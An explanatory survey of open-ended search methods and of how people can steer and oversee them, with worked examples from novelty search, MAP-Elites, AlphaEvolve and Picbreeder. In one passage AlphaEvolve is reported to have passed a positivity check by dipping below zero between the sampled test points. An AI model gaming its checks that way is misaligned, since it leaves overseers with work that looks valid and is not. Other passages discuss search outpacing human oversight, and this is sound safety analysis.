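# Keeping open-ended search within regions humans can understand and endorse

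## What is open-ended search, and where can people intervene in it?

Open-ended search is a computational process meant to keep producing new and interesting artifacts without a fixed final goal. An artifact is anything the process makes that a person can inspect, such as an image, a game level, a program, a robot's way of walking, or a mathematical proof. Ordinary optimization, by contrast, has a target, such as the shortest route or the most accurate classifier, and stops when it reaches that target or runs out of time. The model for open-ended search is biological evolution, which has kept producing new forms for billions of years without a predetermined end state.

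The idea comes from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in computers. In Tierra, an early system, self-copying programs competed for resources on a virtual computer. Parasites evolved, and other programs then evolved to resist them. But Tierra and similar systems struggled to keep producing novelty, as Lehman and Stanley (2011) point out in *Abandoning Objectives*. Open-ended search is still more an ambition than an achievement. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built agents that rewrite their own code, including the code that does the rewriting, but they say their results do not yet establish unbounded improvement. Researchers often define open-endedness relative to an observer, who must keep finding the system's artifacts both new and learnable, as Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) do in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended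 AI Agents*.

### The loop

Most of these systems run the same loop. The program makes altered copies of artifacts it already has, runs each copy and measures the result, either adds the copy to an archive or discards it, and picks parents for the next round from the archive. Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, showed that two well-known algorithms from this family are the same algorithm with different settings for the container, which determines what is kept, and the selection operator, which determines what reproduces.

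AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving computer programs, is a concrete example of this loop. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AlphaEvolve*, the controller draws a parent program and a few others from a database, builds a prompt from them, and has a language model propose an edit. It then applies the edit, runs the new program through an evaluator, and adds the program to the database with its scores. AlphaEvolve is not fully open-ended, because it works toward a score that the user supplies. But it uses the same loop as open-ended search, and people now have a fair amount of experience steering it.

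### Searching for novelty alone

The usual reason for dropping the goal is deception, which means that the steps that lead to a goal often do not look like progress toward it. Lehman and Stanley's example is the Chinese finger trap, where you have to push your fingers together before you can pull them apart. A stepping stone is an artifact whose value lies in what the search can later reach from it, and a search that scores artifacts by their closeness to the goal tends to discard stepping stones.

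Novelty search, their alternative, rewards an artifact only for differing from what the search has found before. The designer first chooses a behavior descriptor, the measured features that decide which artifacts count as different. The novelty of an artifact x is then its average distance, in the space of those features, to its k nearest neighbors among the current population and the archive:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

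where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbor. Suppose the artifacts are robots in a maze, the descriptor is the spot where a robot stops, and k is 2. Earlier robots stopped at (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). A new robot that stops at (1,1) lies at distance 1 from each of its two nearest neighbors and scores 1. One that stops at (4,4) lies at distance 5 from each of its two nearest and scores 5. If the threshold for entering the archive is 3, only the robot at (4,4) gets in. A later robot that stops on the same spot scores (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 and stays out. The location of the exit appears nowhere in the calculation.

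Lehman and Stanley tried this on a maze full of dead ends that run close to the exit. Evolution that rewarded closeness to the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, random selection in 4, and novelty search in 39.

The same paper contains a less famous result that matters more for steering. When the experimenters removed two of the maze's outer walls, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 of 100 for the goal-seeking version. Robots could now be new by wandering into the empty plane in a slightly different direction, which suggests that the walls had guided much of the search. The choice of descriptor guided it too. When the experimenters described each robot only by its distance from the exit, robots in quite different corridors counted as the same, and novelty search solved the original maze in 11 of 40 runs.

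### Quality-diversity search and MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search looks for many different artifacts, each as good as possible of its kind, so it compares performance only among similar artifacts. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020) gives every candidate θ a performance f(θ), which measures how well it solves the problem, and a descriptor b(θ), which records how it solves it. The task is to find, for each possible descriptor value b, the candidate with the highest f(θ) among those for which b(θ) = b.

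MAP-Elites is the simplest widely used algorithm for this. It divides the space of behaviors into cells and keeps the best artifact found in each. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains it with robot designs, where performance is speed and the user chooses height and weight as the dimensions of interest. Dividing each dimension into three gives nine cells.

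Say the run starts with three random designs. Two are short and light, with speeds of 4 and 2, and their cell keeps the faster one. The other is tall and heavy, with a speed of 3. From here on the algorithm repeats a single move. It picks a filled cell at random, alters a copy of the design there, measures the copy, and places it in the cell where its height and weight belong, provided that cell is empty or holds something slower. Four such moves might go like this:

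1. A copy of the short, light robot turns out to be of medium height and light, with a speed of 1. The cell is empty, so the copy goes in, although it is the slowest robot in the archive.
2. A copy of the tall, heavy robot is again tall and heavy, with a speed of 5. It replaces its parent.
3. Another copy of the short, light robot is short and light with a speed of 3. The occupant has a speed of 4, so the algorithm discards the copy.
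4. A copy of the slow robot from the first move comes out tall and light, with a speed of 6, and fills an empty cell.

| | Light | Medium weight | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | 6 | empty | 5 |
| Medium height | 1 | empty | empty |
| Short | 4 | empty | empty |

The fastest robot now descends from the slowest, which a search that kept only the fastest designs would have dropped. Mouret and Clune found something similar when they evolved small neural networks on a much finer grid (512 by 512) and traced the ancestry of four randomly chosen survivors. The lines of descent often passed through distant regions of the map. In 20 runs with equal budgets, MAP-Elites also found better single networks than an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance, though they called their data preliminary. In the robot example, some cells may stay empty permanently because no robot of that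 height and weight can exist.

The method is still in use. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), a system in which language-model agents write and test programs, applies the same rule for entering a cell. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve's database is partly inspired by MAP-Elites. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source system, beat AlphaEvolve's results only when it used cells rather than a plain list of the best programs so far.

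### Where a person can get a hand in

The loop offers five places to intervene, and they differ a lot in how much foresight they demand.

People can influence what the system generates. AlphaEvolve's users mark which blocks of code it may change and write advice into the prompt. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used it to search for small Nikodym sets, a type of point set in a finite geometry whose plane has q² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. When the researchers told it only that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more when q is large, it quickly found sets that left out on the order of q^(3/2) points.

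People can also choose the parents. In interactive evolution, a person does this in every generation. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2012) combined this approach with novelty search. More often, a person writes a rule that chooses the parents automatically. In the main hyperagent experiments, the rule favors agents that perform well and have few working offspring so far, and the agents cannot edit the rule.

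Someone has to decide which artifacts enter the archive. Novelty search uses a threshold, and MAP-Elites uses its cell rule. AlphaEvolve's users can add a language model that grades programs for a quality such as simplicity, and can also have the system discard programs that fail. Sheth and colleagues suggest that people might filter which artifacts pass to later rounds. Filtering is powerful because an artifact kept out of the archive has no descendants, so a wrong rejection also loses everything that might have come from it.

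Less obviously, people also choose the dimensions along which artifacts count as different. *RankEvolve* (2026), a search for document-retrieval algorithms, sorts programs by code length and by edit distance from the rest of the population. Two programs that work on different principles can therefore land in the same cell, where only one will survive. Adding a dimension can also be a better way to get more of a trait than rewarding it. In earlier work by Clune and others, evolved soft robots rarely used a stiff, bone-like material, which the researchers wanted more of. Rewarding bone might have produced robots with far too much of it. If the amount of bone is a dimension, the search looks for the best robot at every level of bone.

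Finally, people can control what leaves the system. Zhang and colleagues ran all generated code in sealed containers with no general network access and logged every change. In engineering, the person who controls the output is its user, such as the designer Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describe, who picks from a few thousand finished solutions based on looks or ease of manufacture. Controlling the output requires the least foresight of these interventions, but it doesn't redirect the search.

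People could hand any of these controls over to the system. Zhang and colleagues report early experiments in which the system improves its own rule for choosing parents. They kept selection and evaluation fixed in their main experiments, partly for safety, and list handing them over as promising future work.

### Why the handles are hard to use

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that open-ended search is hard to control because its designer influences the results only indirectly. She sets incentives for a whole system of innovation and then observes what it produces, rather than specifying a product. Her role is closer to that of an economic regulator or a research funder than to that of an engineer.

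They distinguish three levels of goals and incentives that can diverge. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, which normally includes not causing harm. The explicit incentives are the pressures written into the algorithm. In ordinary optimization these nearly coincide, since someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentives are closer to a hypothesis about which conditions will produce the desired result. Someone hoping for intelligence might reward only survival and reproduction, because evolution once produced intelligence that way. The third level appears if the search produces agents that can learn, since those agents have incentives of their own. Evolution gave humans hunger because eating helped our ancestors survive, but in rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation.

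Ecoffet and colleagues are not sure that designers should close these gaps. They argue that nearly everything of moral worth in human life came from humans using reason, which evolution had shaped for survival, to question their inherited desires. A search that held its products strictly to its explicit incentives would have prevented this. The argument seems right, but it rests on one case, whose outcome is tolerable by the standards of the humans it produced. Ecoffet and colleagues also leave open whether agents from another search would come to share human values.

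Ecoffet and colleagues cite mixed evidence from biology on whether steering works. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and a Russian experiment bred tame foxes in about 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production produced "killer bees" in the Americas, and the cane toads that people released in Australia did great ecological damage without affecting the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that the products of an open-ended process can respond very well to later shaping, while the effects of intervening in a whole ecology are hard to predict. One difference directly relevant to the loop is that the breeders kept choosing the parents in each generation, while nobody chose the parents of the toads or bees once they were loose.

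People who intervene repeatedly still have to keep up with the search. Sheth and colleagues note that guidance suited to an early stage can stop working as the system and its surroundings change, and Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems may evolve faster than people can audit them. Good incentives can also be hard to find, even when the goal is clear. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem for AlphaEvolve. But the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other specialists using the same system, spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. Learning what to ask for appears to take much longer than setting up a run. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore make few recommendations and mostly propose experiments, including a benchmark for reaching desired regions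 of a search space without ever evaluating a candidate from forbidden ones.

### Understanding and endorsing

A person may want to understand the artifacts of a steered search, which means being able to check them, explain them and learn from them. They may also want to endorse the artifacts, which means judging on reflection that they are worth keeping and building on. AlphaEvolve has produced some artifacts that meet only the first goal and others that meet only the second.

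Georgiev and colleagues sometimes had to enforce a condition such as "this function is positive everywhere" with a program that tested only a finite set of points. A function can pass such a test by dipping below zero between the points, and AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes of this kind. Anyone can understand the trick once they have seen it, but no mathematician would accept it as a solution. Researchers in the field have long seen similar behavior. Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, compare it to stories in which a genie takes a wish too literally.

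By contrast, when the same mathematicians had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search for a construction, instead of programs that write one down, the programs were hard to interpret. The mathematicians used them anyway because they could examine the constructions the programs found. One of these constructions, for the arithmetic Kakeya problem, later inspired a separate paper by Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians.

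## Can open-endedness be defined by what an observer can learn, and must the observer be human?

One way to keep an open-ended search understandable is to make understanding part of the definition of open-endedness. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a 2024 position paper by Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines a system as open-ended from the perspective of an observer if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable for that observer. Its example is a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs new but could never grasp the principles behind them. A superintelligent alien could understand every design but might find none of them new. A student of aerospace engineering would find them new and could learn from them, so of the three observers, the system would be open-ended only for the student.

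### Novelty and learnability

The system produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃, …. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer uses a statistical model to predict a later one, X_T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how far off the prediction is. Because the system may behave randomly, the definition uses the expected loss E[ℓ(t, T)], an average over everything the system might have produced.

The system is novel if

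for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

No matter when the observer stops updating her model, every artifact after that point will eventually be followed by one that is harder for her to predict.

The system is learnable if

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Here the artifact stays fixed and the observer's experience grows. The more of its predecessors she has seen, the better she predicts it.

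Two examples of random noise show why the definition needs both novelty and learnability. In the first, Hughes and colleagues imagine a television that shows only static. A die works the same way and is easier to calculate with. An observer who watches someone roll a die soon learns that each face comes up a sixth of the time. She still can't predict the next roll, but her expected loss is the same for the next roll as for the thousandth, so novelty fails. In the second example, someone keeps switching the television to a new channel, each with its own arbitrary pattern of noise. Each switch may surprise the observer, but she can't use the old channels to predict the next one. Watching for longer doesn't help her, so learnability fails.

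Hughes and colleagues account for what is interesting through the observer's loss function, though their definition never uses the word "interesting". The observer's choice of loss determines which features of an artifact she tries to predict. Their example is a research student who follows another laboratory's papers, ignoring the font and paying close attention to a new method. A typographer reading the same papers with a loss that covered only the font would find nothing new after the first few.

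Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) had proposed a weaker definition in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. For them, an observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time, it will later generate something new to that observer. The process must therefore generate infinitely many distinct things, but the observer doesn't have to learn anything from them. They acknowledge that this allows trivial cases. A process that sets the goal of counting to 1, then to 2, then to 3 is open-ended for what they call a naive observer. One of their remedies is a more demanding observer who accepts only what is "substantially" or "interestingly" new, which leaves the observer with the hard task of deciding what qualifies. The definition of Hughes and colleagues excludes counting without relying on that judgment, because once an observer has worked out the rule, she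 predicts every later number perfectly, and no later number is harder to predict than the one before.

Sheth and colleagues use the stricter definition, and *ROTATE* (2025) argues that its method for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners qualifies as open-ended under that definition.

### Why the choice of observer matters for safety

Nobody can watch a system forever, so Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness up to a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. A person watching it train would see it acquire one new ability after another, but the novelty starts to level off after about a month because the richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network are limited. Hughes and colleagues therefore call AdA finitely open-ended, with a horizon of about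 a month.

The observer's memory can also set the horizon. Suppose someone reads Wikipedia articles in an order where each builds on earlier ones. The sequence is open-ended for her until her memory is full. After that she begins to forget, and once she has forgotten what a derivative is, the article on the chain rule becomes harder again.

A small constructed example separates the two kinds of limit. Suppose a system turns out proofs, each of which builds on the one before, and a reader's loss on proof T after reading t proofs is simply the distance between them:

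ℓ(t, T) = T − t.

Both conditions hold. For a fixed t, a later proof always has a higher loss, and for a fixed T, reading more always lowers it. Now take a reader who stops learning after the sixth proof, so that her loss is

ℓ(t, T) = T − min(t, 6).

| Proofs read | Proof 10, reader who keeps learning | Proof 10, reader who stops at six | Proof 20, reader who keeps learning | Proof 20, reader who stops at six |
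|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 14 |

Proof 20 is harder than proof 10 for both readers at every stage, so novelty continues for both. But the second reader learns nothing from proofs seven and eight, even though the system itself did nothing different at step seven. Her loss on proof 10 stays at 4, so learnability fails. For a machine with room for sixty proofs, the loss would be T − min(t, 60), and the system would still count as open-ended long after she had stopped learning.

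Hughes and colleagues treat human observers as the most important ones for safety because a superhuman system may have a larger memory than people do, and so could still judge itself open-ended after people no longer would. By then, people could no longer give it informed oversight. Hughes and colleagues conclude that any open-ended system worth building should be able to help its human observers keep up, and they suggest designing systems whose goal is to teach those observers.

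On this view, legibility (how well a given person can understand an artifact) is part of open-endedness and doesn't limit it, because a search that outruns people is no longer open-ended for them. This conclusion depends partly on how the term is defined. The proofs after the sixth still exist, and someone who wanted them loses something if the search is held back until its reader can follow. The definition also doesn't specify which humans count. An average Go player stops learning from a very strong program sooner than an expert does. Hughes and colleagues observe that human technology depends on compressing knowledge into a form that our collective memory can hold, so the natural observer may be a whole community of specialists. A search could then be open-ended for humanity even if nearly everyone it affected was in the second reader's position.

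### What a novel and learnable search can still get wrong

The definition is about prediction, so it places no limit on harm. A system that designs computer viruses, each slightly more cunning than the last, meets both conditions if a security expert can follow how the viruses change, but she may not endorse any of them. Hughes and colleagues discuss such dangers separately from the definition. Sheth and colleagues add a limit by giving each future artifact a harm, h, and calling the artifact acceptably safe if its expected harm, given what the observer now knows, stays below a threshold. They define a similar measure for how badly an artifact fits human values, and state that novelty and learnability alone do not determine it.

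They also argue that novelty makes safety harder to certify. If there will always be later artifacts that are less likely under the observer's present model, her judgment of today's artifacts may not apply to them. That seems right, although an artifact that is harder to predict isn't necessarily more dangerous. A search for wallpaper patterns could keep producing less predictable designs without hurting anyone. The argument shows that a safety judgment can go out of date, and how quickly depends on what the search can make.

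Learnability also doesn't imply understanding, because the definition guarantees only that the observer's predictions improve. She might learn to predict which opening a game-playing program will choose without being able to explain the choice, or predict the form of a proof without being able to check it.

Even that guarantee holds only on average. Suppose an observer's loss on some artifact is 5 in each of a hundred copies of a run. After she has seen a longer history, it is 3 in 99 of the copies and 103 in the last one. The mean has fallen from 5 to 4, as learnability requires, yet in one copy she has lost track of what the system is doing. Hughes and colleagues suggest a more practical version of the condition, in which the probability that more history fails to help must stay below some small number δ. This example still passes with δ at 0.05, because the condition limits how often the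 observer loses track but not how badly. A person overseeing a single run also can't observe the average, because she sees only one copy, which may be the one where her loss is 103.

The definition also doesn't require the search to be thorough. Hughes and colleagues point to Go programs built on the same design as AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player. Researchers found strategies that beat these programs and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. Training had produced a long series of novel and learnable ways to play but had left this basic weakness. A person overseeing a search can therefore understand everything it has produced and still not know about the gaps in it.

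Zhu and Van Roy (2026) raise another objection in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*. They argue that an agent can keep generating behavior that an observer finds novel and learnable without acquiring any information that improves its own performance. They work with bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose average payoffs it doesn't know. For each level of expected reward, they define a "bit-equivalent", the least information about the environment that an agent needs to choose an action that earns that much. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent keeps growing in proportion to time.

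Eight slot machines fail this test because picking out any one of them takes at most three bits, which limits how much useful information the gambler can ever need. Zhu and Van Roy's open-ended environment has infinitely many switches. Each adds an unknown amount to the payoff, drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. Only about one switch in six raises the payoff, and the agent can keep doing better by finding more of these helpful switches.

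The criticism identifies a real gap, and Hughes and colleagues come close to conceding it when they warn that an open-ended system in a broad domain may end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. A person could find obscure theorems novel and learnable for a very long time. But the proposed replacement needs a reward, which open-ended search was meant to avoid, and so far it covers only bandit problems. It also has no role for a human observer, so an agent could meet the standard with information that no person could read.

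Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, also define open-endedness without an outside observer. They start from a small set of primitives, basic operations such as comparing or retrieving, and a set of rules for combining them. The closure is everything that the rules can build from the primitives, and open-endedness is the capacity to search an unbounded closure. Something is interesting if it enlarges the agent's own closure, for instance a new primitive that makes new combinations possible. This avoids arguments about whose perspective matters. They hope that reusable primitives will also make systems easier to interpret, which is plausible, since a person who knew the parts would have somewhere to start. But a person can know all the parts and still be unable to follow a very long combination of them, as with machine code. The definition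 of Hughes and colleagues can at least be used to identify when that happens, because it depends on what the observer can learn.

### When the observer starts to steer

Hughes and colleagues require that the observer not intervene in the system. This matters for steering because a person who chooses the parents or filters the archive is intervening. She may find the resulting artifacts novel and learnable partly because she keeps picking the ones that are, so she is no longer judging the search as an outsider.

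One way around this is to count the person and the software as one system and have someone else observe it. Hughes and colleagues describe a joint human-AI system of this kind in discussing safety. But this changes who has to understand the artifacts. The person who chose every parent knows how each artifact came about, while a newcomer sees only the results, so a steered search can be easy to follow for the person steering it and opaque to everyone else. Hughes and colleagues want people to guide open-ended systems, but they say that directing one toward an objective while keeping it open-ended is an unsolved problem.

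The observer must also fix her loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. If she could choose it afterwards, she could discard the artifacts, invent better ones and declare the system open-ended because of those. The rule is sensible, but it fits badly with how people come to value new things. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, describe a "verifier gap", the difficulty of judging a new concept with criteria that existed before it. Entropy and the gene proved valuable through the theories and experiments they made possible, rather than by scoring well on an earlier measure. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of societies of language-model agents, raises a related problem. Most definitions of open-endedness require researchers to specify beforehand which dimensions they will analyze, but open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions that nobody fully anticipated.

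An observer could avoid missing anything by choosing a loss that covers every feature of an artifact, but then a paper's font would count along with its method, and the loss would no longer pick out what is interesting. So she has to choose between a narrow loss that may overlook the most important discoveries and a broad one that counts trivia as progress. People normally deal with this by changing their minds about what matters as they go, which the definition forbids for good reason.

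Hughes and colleagues introduce the proxy observer, a model inside the system that steers the search toward artifacts that the true, external observer will find novel and learnable. Earlier proxies used simple signals, such as the error in an agent's prediction of its reward. Newer ones can be models trained on large amounts of human data, including language models that judge which tasks are interesting. An agent that learns by playing against itself is its own proxy observer, because it improves by responding to its own latest discoveries.

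Even with a proxy observer, the person outside the system still decides whether it is open-ended. In the proof example, a proxy that can take in sixty proofs would still learn from the twentieth and keep the search going in that direction, although the human reader had stopped learning at the sixth. Sharing her taste in proofs would not prevent this. The proxy would also need an accurate estimate of how much she can take in, and a model trained to imitate people's preferences doesn't automatically have one.

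### AI models as observers

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) use a proxy of this kind in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*. Their method, ASAL, searches for artificial-life simulations that stay interesting to watch. It uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to turn each frame of a simulation into a list of numbers, so that frames with similar content get similar lists. ASAL measures how similar each frame is to the earlier frame most like it, and the average of these similarities is the simulation's score. A low average means that the simulation keeps showing things unlike anything it has shown before. Kumar and colleagues say that the choice of representation "embodies the observer", and they use CLIP's representation as a stand-in for a human's.

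They scored all 262,144 members of a family of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbors are alive. Conway's Game of Life, a member of this family known for its lifelike patterns, came out in the top 5 percent, and the highest-scoring automata produced patterns that neither froze nor exploded. This result is encouraging but fairly weak support for the score, since the top 5 percent contains about 13,000 automata. In a separate task, finding a varied set of simulations, Kumar and colleagues replaced CLIP with a comparison of raw pixels, and the variety looked clearly less meaningful to them. A second image model, trained without captions, did almost as well as CLIP. The choice of representation evidently matters, but training on captions may not matter much.

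ASAL measures novelty but not learnability, and Hughes and colleagues require both. It compares frames with earlier frames, and CLIP learns nothing during the search, so the score has no term for learnability. A simulation could score well by showing a series of unrelated scenes, like a television that someone keeps switching to a new channel. Kumar and colleagues seem to have been aware of a similar risk. They left out one very flexible type of simulation because they suspected it could vary too freely for the search to find meaningful structure.

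A follow-up paper, *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025), suggests that novelty and coherence can conflict. It added a second model, Gemma-3, which was given a video of the current simulation and proposed in words what the next one should look like. The experiments used Lenia, a smooth version of the Game of Life, and started from nine prompts. When the search pursued only the newest proposal, the novelty score, which averaged about 0.05, rose by a mean of 0.009, but the simulations jumped between forms and later ones did not resemble earlier ones. When the search had to satisfy every proposal so far, the stages built on each other and were easier to interpret, but the mean gain was 0.002, with an uncertainty twice as large. Some of these runs got stuck. In the one that began with "a flower", Gemma-3 repeated the word "fragment"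 in its last four proposals. With nine prompts and one kind of simulation, the evidence is only suggestive, but the search that was easier for a person to follow also stopped producing much that was new.

Whether it matters that the observer is a machine depends on how much observers differ. Hughes and colleagues leave open the possibility that all reasonable observers would eventually agree. This would happen if their predictions all came to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every program that could have generated the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. But real observers run out of memory and time long before that point.

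Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, argue that what yields learning progress for a person need not yield it for a machine, because the two learn differently and have different prior knowledge. A language model that imitates human judgments of interest may therefore be a poor guide to what an artificial learner should study next, and it has no special insight into what it could still learn itself. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also argue that a truly open-ended system must run without people filtering its output.

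Herrmann and Schmidhuber instead measure interest from the learner's side, as the progress it can expect to make in compressing what it knows. Suppose a system has stored a long record of tides. A series of coin flips would give it nothing to compress. A repeating pattern of ones and zeros can be compressed, but it doesn't help compress the tide record. A table of the moon's positions is much more interesting, because it lets the system describe the tides more briefly as well. But a system has to choose what to study before it knows how much it will learn. So Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider the shortest program that can reproduce the data within a given running time. As the time limit increases, shorter programs become usable, and each drop in length is a discovery. They ask whether past drops predict future ones, and prove that the probability of another drop falls exponentially with the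 time since the last one. Experiments on three very simple kinds of computer showed the same trend, so roughly speaking, a learner should move on from material that has stopped yielding discoveries.

The requirement that people stay out of the loop is a stipulation about what counts as "open-ended" and does not follow from the mathematics. The claim that people and machines learn from different things is much harder to dismiss. If it makes human learning progress a poor guide to what a machine can learn, the reverse is also true, and nothing in particular keeps a search that follows its own compression progress within what people can understand. Hughes and colleagues propose measuring human learning directly, by testing how well people predict a system's artifacts as they see more of them. Running the same test on the proxy observer would show when it was still learning but people were not.

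## What did Picbreeder show about people steering a search without a goal?

Picbreeder was a website, opened in August 2007, where people bred pictures by picking the ones they liked. Other users carried on from those pictures, and the site had no goal. It is the standard example of an open-ended search that people steered themselves, without a proxy observer. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes the system and its first three years.

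### How users bred pictures

A small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, draws each picture. It takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and distance from the center of the image, and returns a hue, a saturation and a brightness. Running it for every pixel produces the whole picture. Each node adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple function such as a sine or a bell curve, and passes on the result.

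These functions give the pictures their structure. The bell curve e^(−x²) is 0.78 at both x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, so a node that computes it has the same value on the left and right of the picture. A sine of y repeats, which makes stripes. If later nodes combine the two, changing one weight can alter both sides of the picture at once.

A bias toward symmetry and repetition isn't enough to make pictures interesting. Secretan and colleagues also evolved CPPNs by picking parents at random, for about as many generations as the users' pictures had taken. The resulting pictures had more structure than random pixels but didn't look like anything.

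The variation came from an algorithm called NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies), which starts with very small networks. When it copies a parent, it changes some of the weights and occasionally adds a node or a connection. Pictures can therefore become more complex over the generations without anyone choosing the network's size in advance.

A user saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and got 15 offspring. She repeated this until she had a picture she wanted to publish. Any other user could then continue breeding from the published picture, which the site called branching, while the original stayed in the archive.

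Branching also let Picbreeder users with different tastes work separately, so the site didn't have to average their preferences. The Living Image Project, a similar site, had visitors vote on each generation. It took 14 months and 8,346 votes to get through 25 generations, and visitors who wanted different things had no way to coordinate.

In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, a set of slides about the project, Stanley describes how he found a picture of a car without looking for one. He had branched from another user's alien face because he wanted more alien faces. Then the eyes moved down and turned into wheels. He would never have picked the alien as a starting point for a car, and he says he wouldn't have evolved the alien himself.

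### The first three years

By August 2010 Picbreeder had over 7,500 published pictures and more than 500 registered users. The researchers had made 827 of the pictures themselves. Most of the pictures (88.1 percent) branched from another one. The average picture took about 20 generations in the session that produced it, but had 151 generations behind it in total, spread over nearly ten earlier sessions.

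A person using an interactive evolution system alone normally gives up after 10 to 20 generations. Of Picbreeder's 763 "top-rated" pictures (those with at least three ratings and an average of 3 or more), only 1.97 percent had evolved within 20 generations. By branching from one another's pictures, users took the search further than one person normally would.

It's less clear that evolving pictures for more generations made them better. The top-rated pictures had evolved for 154 generations on average, compared with 151 for pictures overall. Among pictures with at least one rating, the correlation between generations and average rating was only 0.088. Ratings were sparse (1.37 per picture on average), which could hide a real relationship. But the number of users who branched from a picture was also nearly uncorrelated with its generations (−0.02 in a one-month sample). Secretan and colleagues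 compare this to painting, where people may like the Mona Lisa as much as anything that came later.

Top-rated pictures had an average of 0.37 top-rated children, against 0.09 for all pictures. They may have been better parents, which would be a reason to breed from them, or they may just have had more chances. About four times as many users branched from top-rated pictures (1.09 against 0.27), and the site displayed them on its front page.

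Most top-rated pictures did not have top-rated parents, which matters more for anyone thinking of filtering an archive. The 763 top-rated pictures averaged 0.37 top-rated children each, so only about 280 of them had top-rated parents. The other 63 percent or so came from lower-rated or unrated pictures, or started from scratch. If users had been able to breed only from top-rated pictures, many of the lines that led to the site's best-liked pictures would have ended early. Picbreeder kept everything, and its front page included a random selection so that less popular pictures also had a chance of being seen.

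The steering was also shared much less widely than the totals suggest. Ten users, about 2 percent of those registered, published over half of the top-rated pictures. One person published more than 2,500 pictures, around a third of the archive. Most visitors only looked at the pictures. So the archive mainly reflects the taste of a few very committed people.

Secretan and colleagues called Picbreeder "no match for true expert practitioners" and acknowledged that some older systems, which had effects such as blurs and fractals built in, made pictures that were at least as attractive. They thought Picbreeder was unusual in how many of its pictures resembled something recognizable, even though its designers had built in little aesthetic bias.

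### Trying to find the same pictures on purpose

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six pictures from Picbreeder and tried to evolve them again as explicit targets. They used the same NEAT software and the same kind of network, but selected images by a score for resemblance to the target instead of by human choice.

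The score compares the brightness of each pixel, and the differences between neighboring pixels, with those of the target. If c is a value in the candidate and t is the corresponding value in the target, the penalty is

d(c, t) = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|).

The average of these penalties is the error, and the fitness is 1 − error². A run succeeded if its fitness rose above 0.75, which requires an error below 0.5. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 pictures per generation.

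| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Connections in the original network | Average connections in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | 12 | none succeeded |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | 75 | none succeeded |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | 57 | none succeeded |

The Skull had originally taken 74 generations of 15 pictures, or about 1,100 pictures. A failed run went through 4.5 million.

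Woolley and Stanley blame the goal itself. The person who bred the Eye passed through about seven generations of pictures that looked nothing like an eye, and the Skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish. Scoring pictures by their resemblance to the target would give such ancestors low scores even though they lead to it. Novelty search was designed to avoid this problem, known as deception. In this case, the researchers knew that the algorithm could produce the target because it had already done so.

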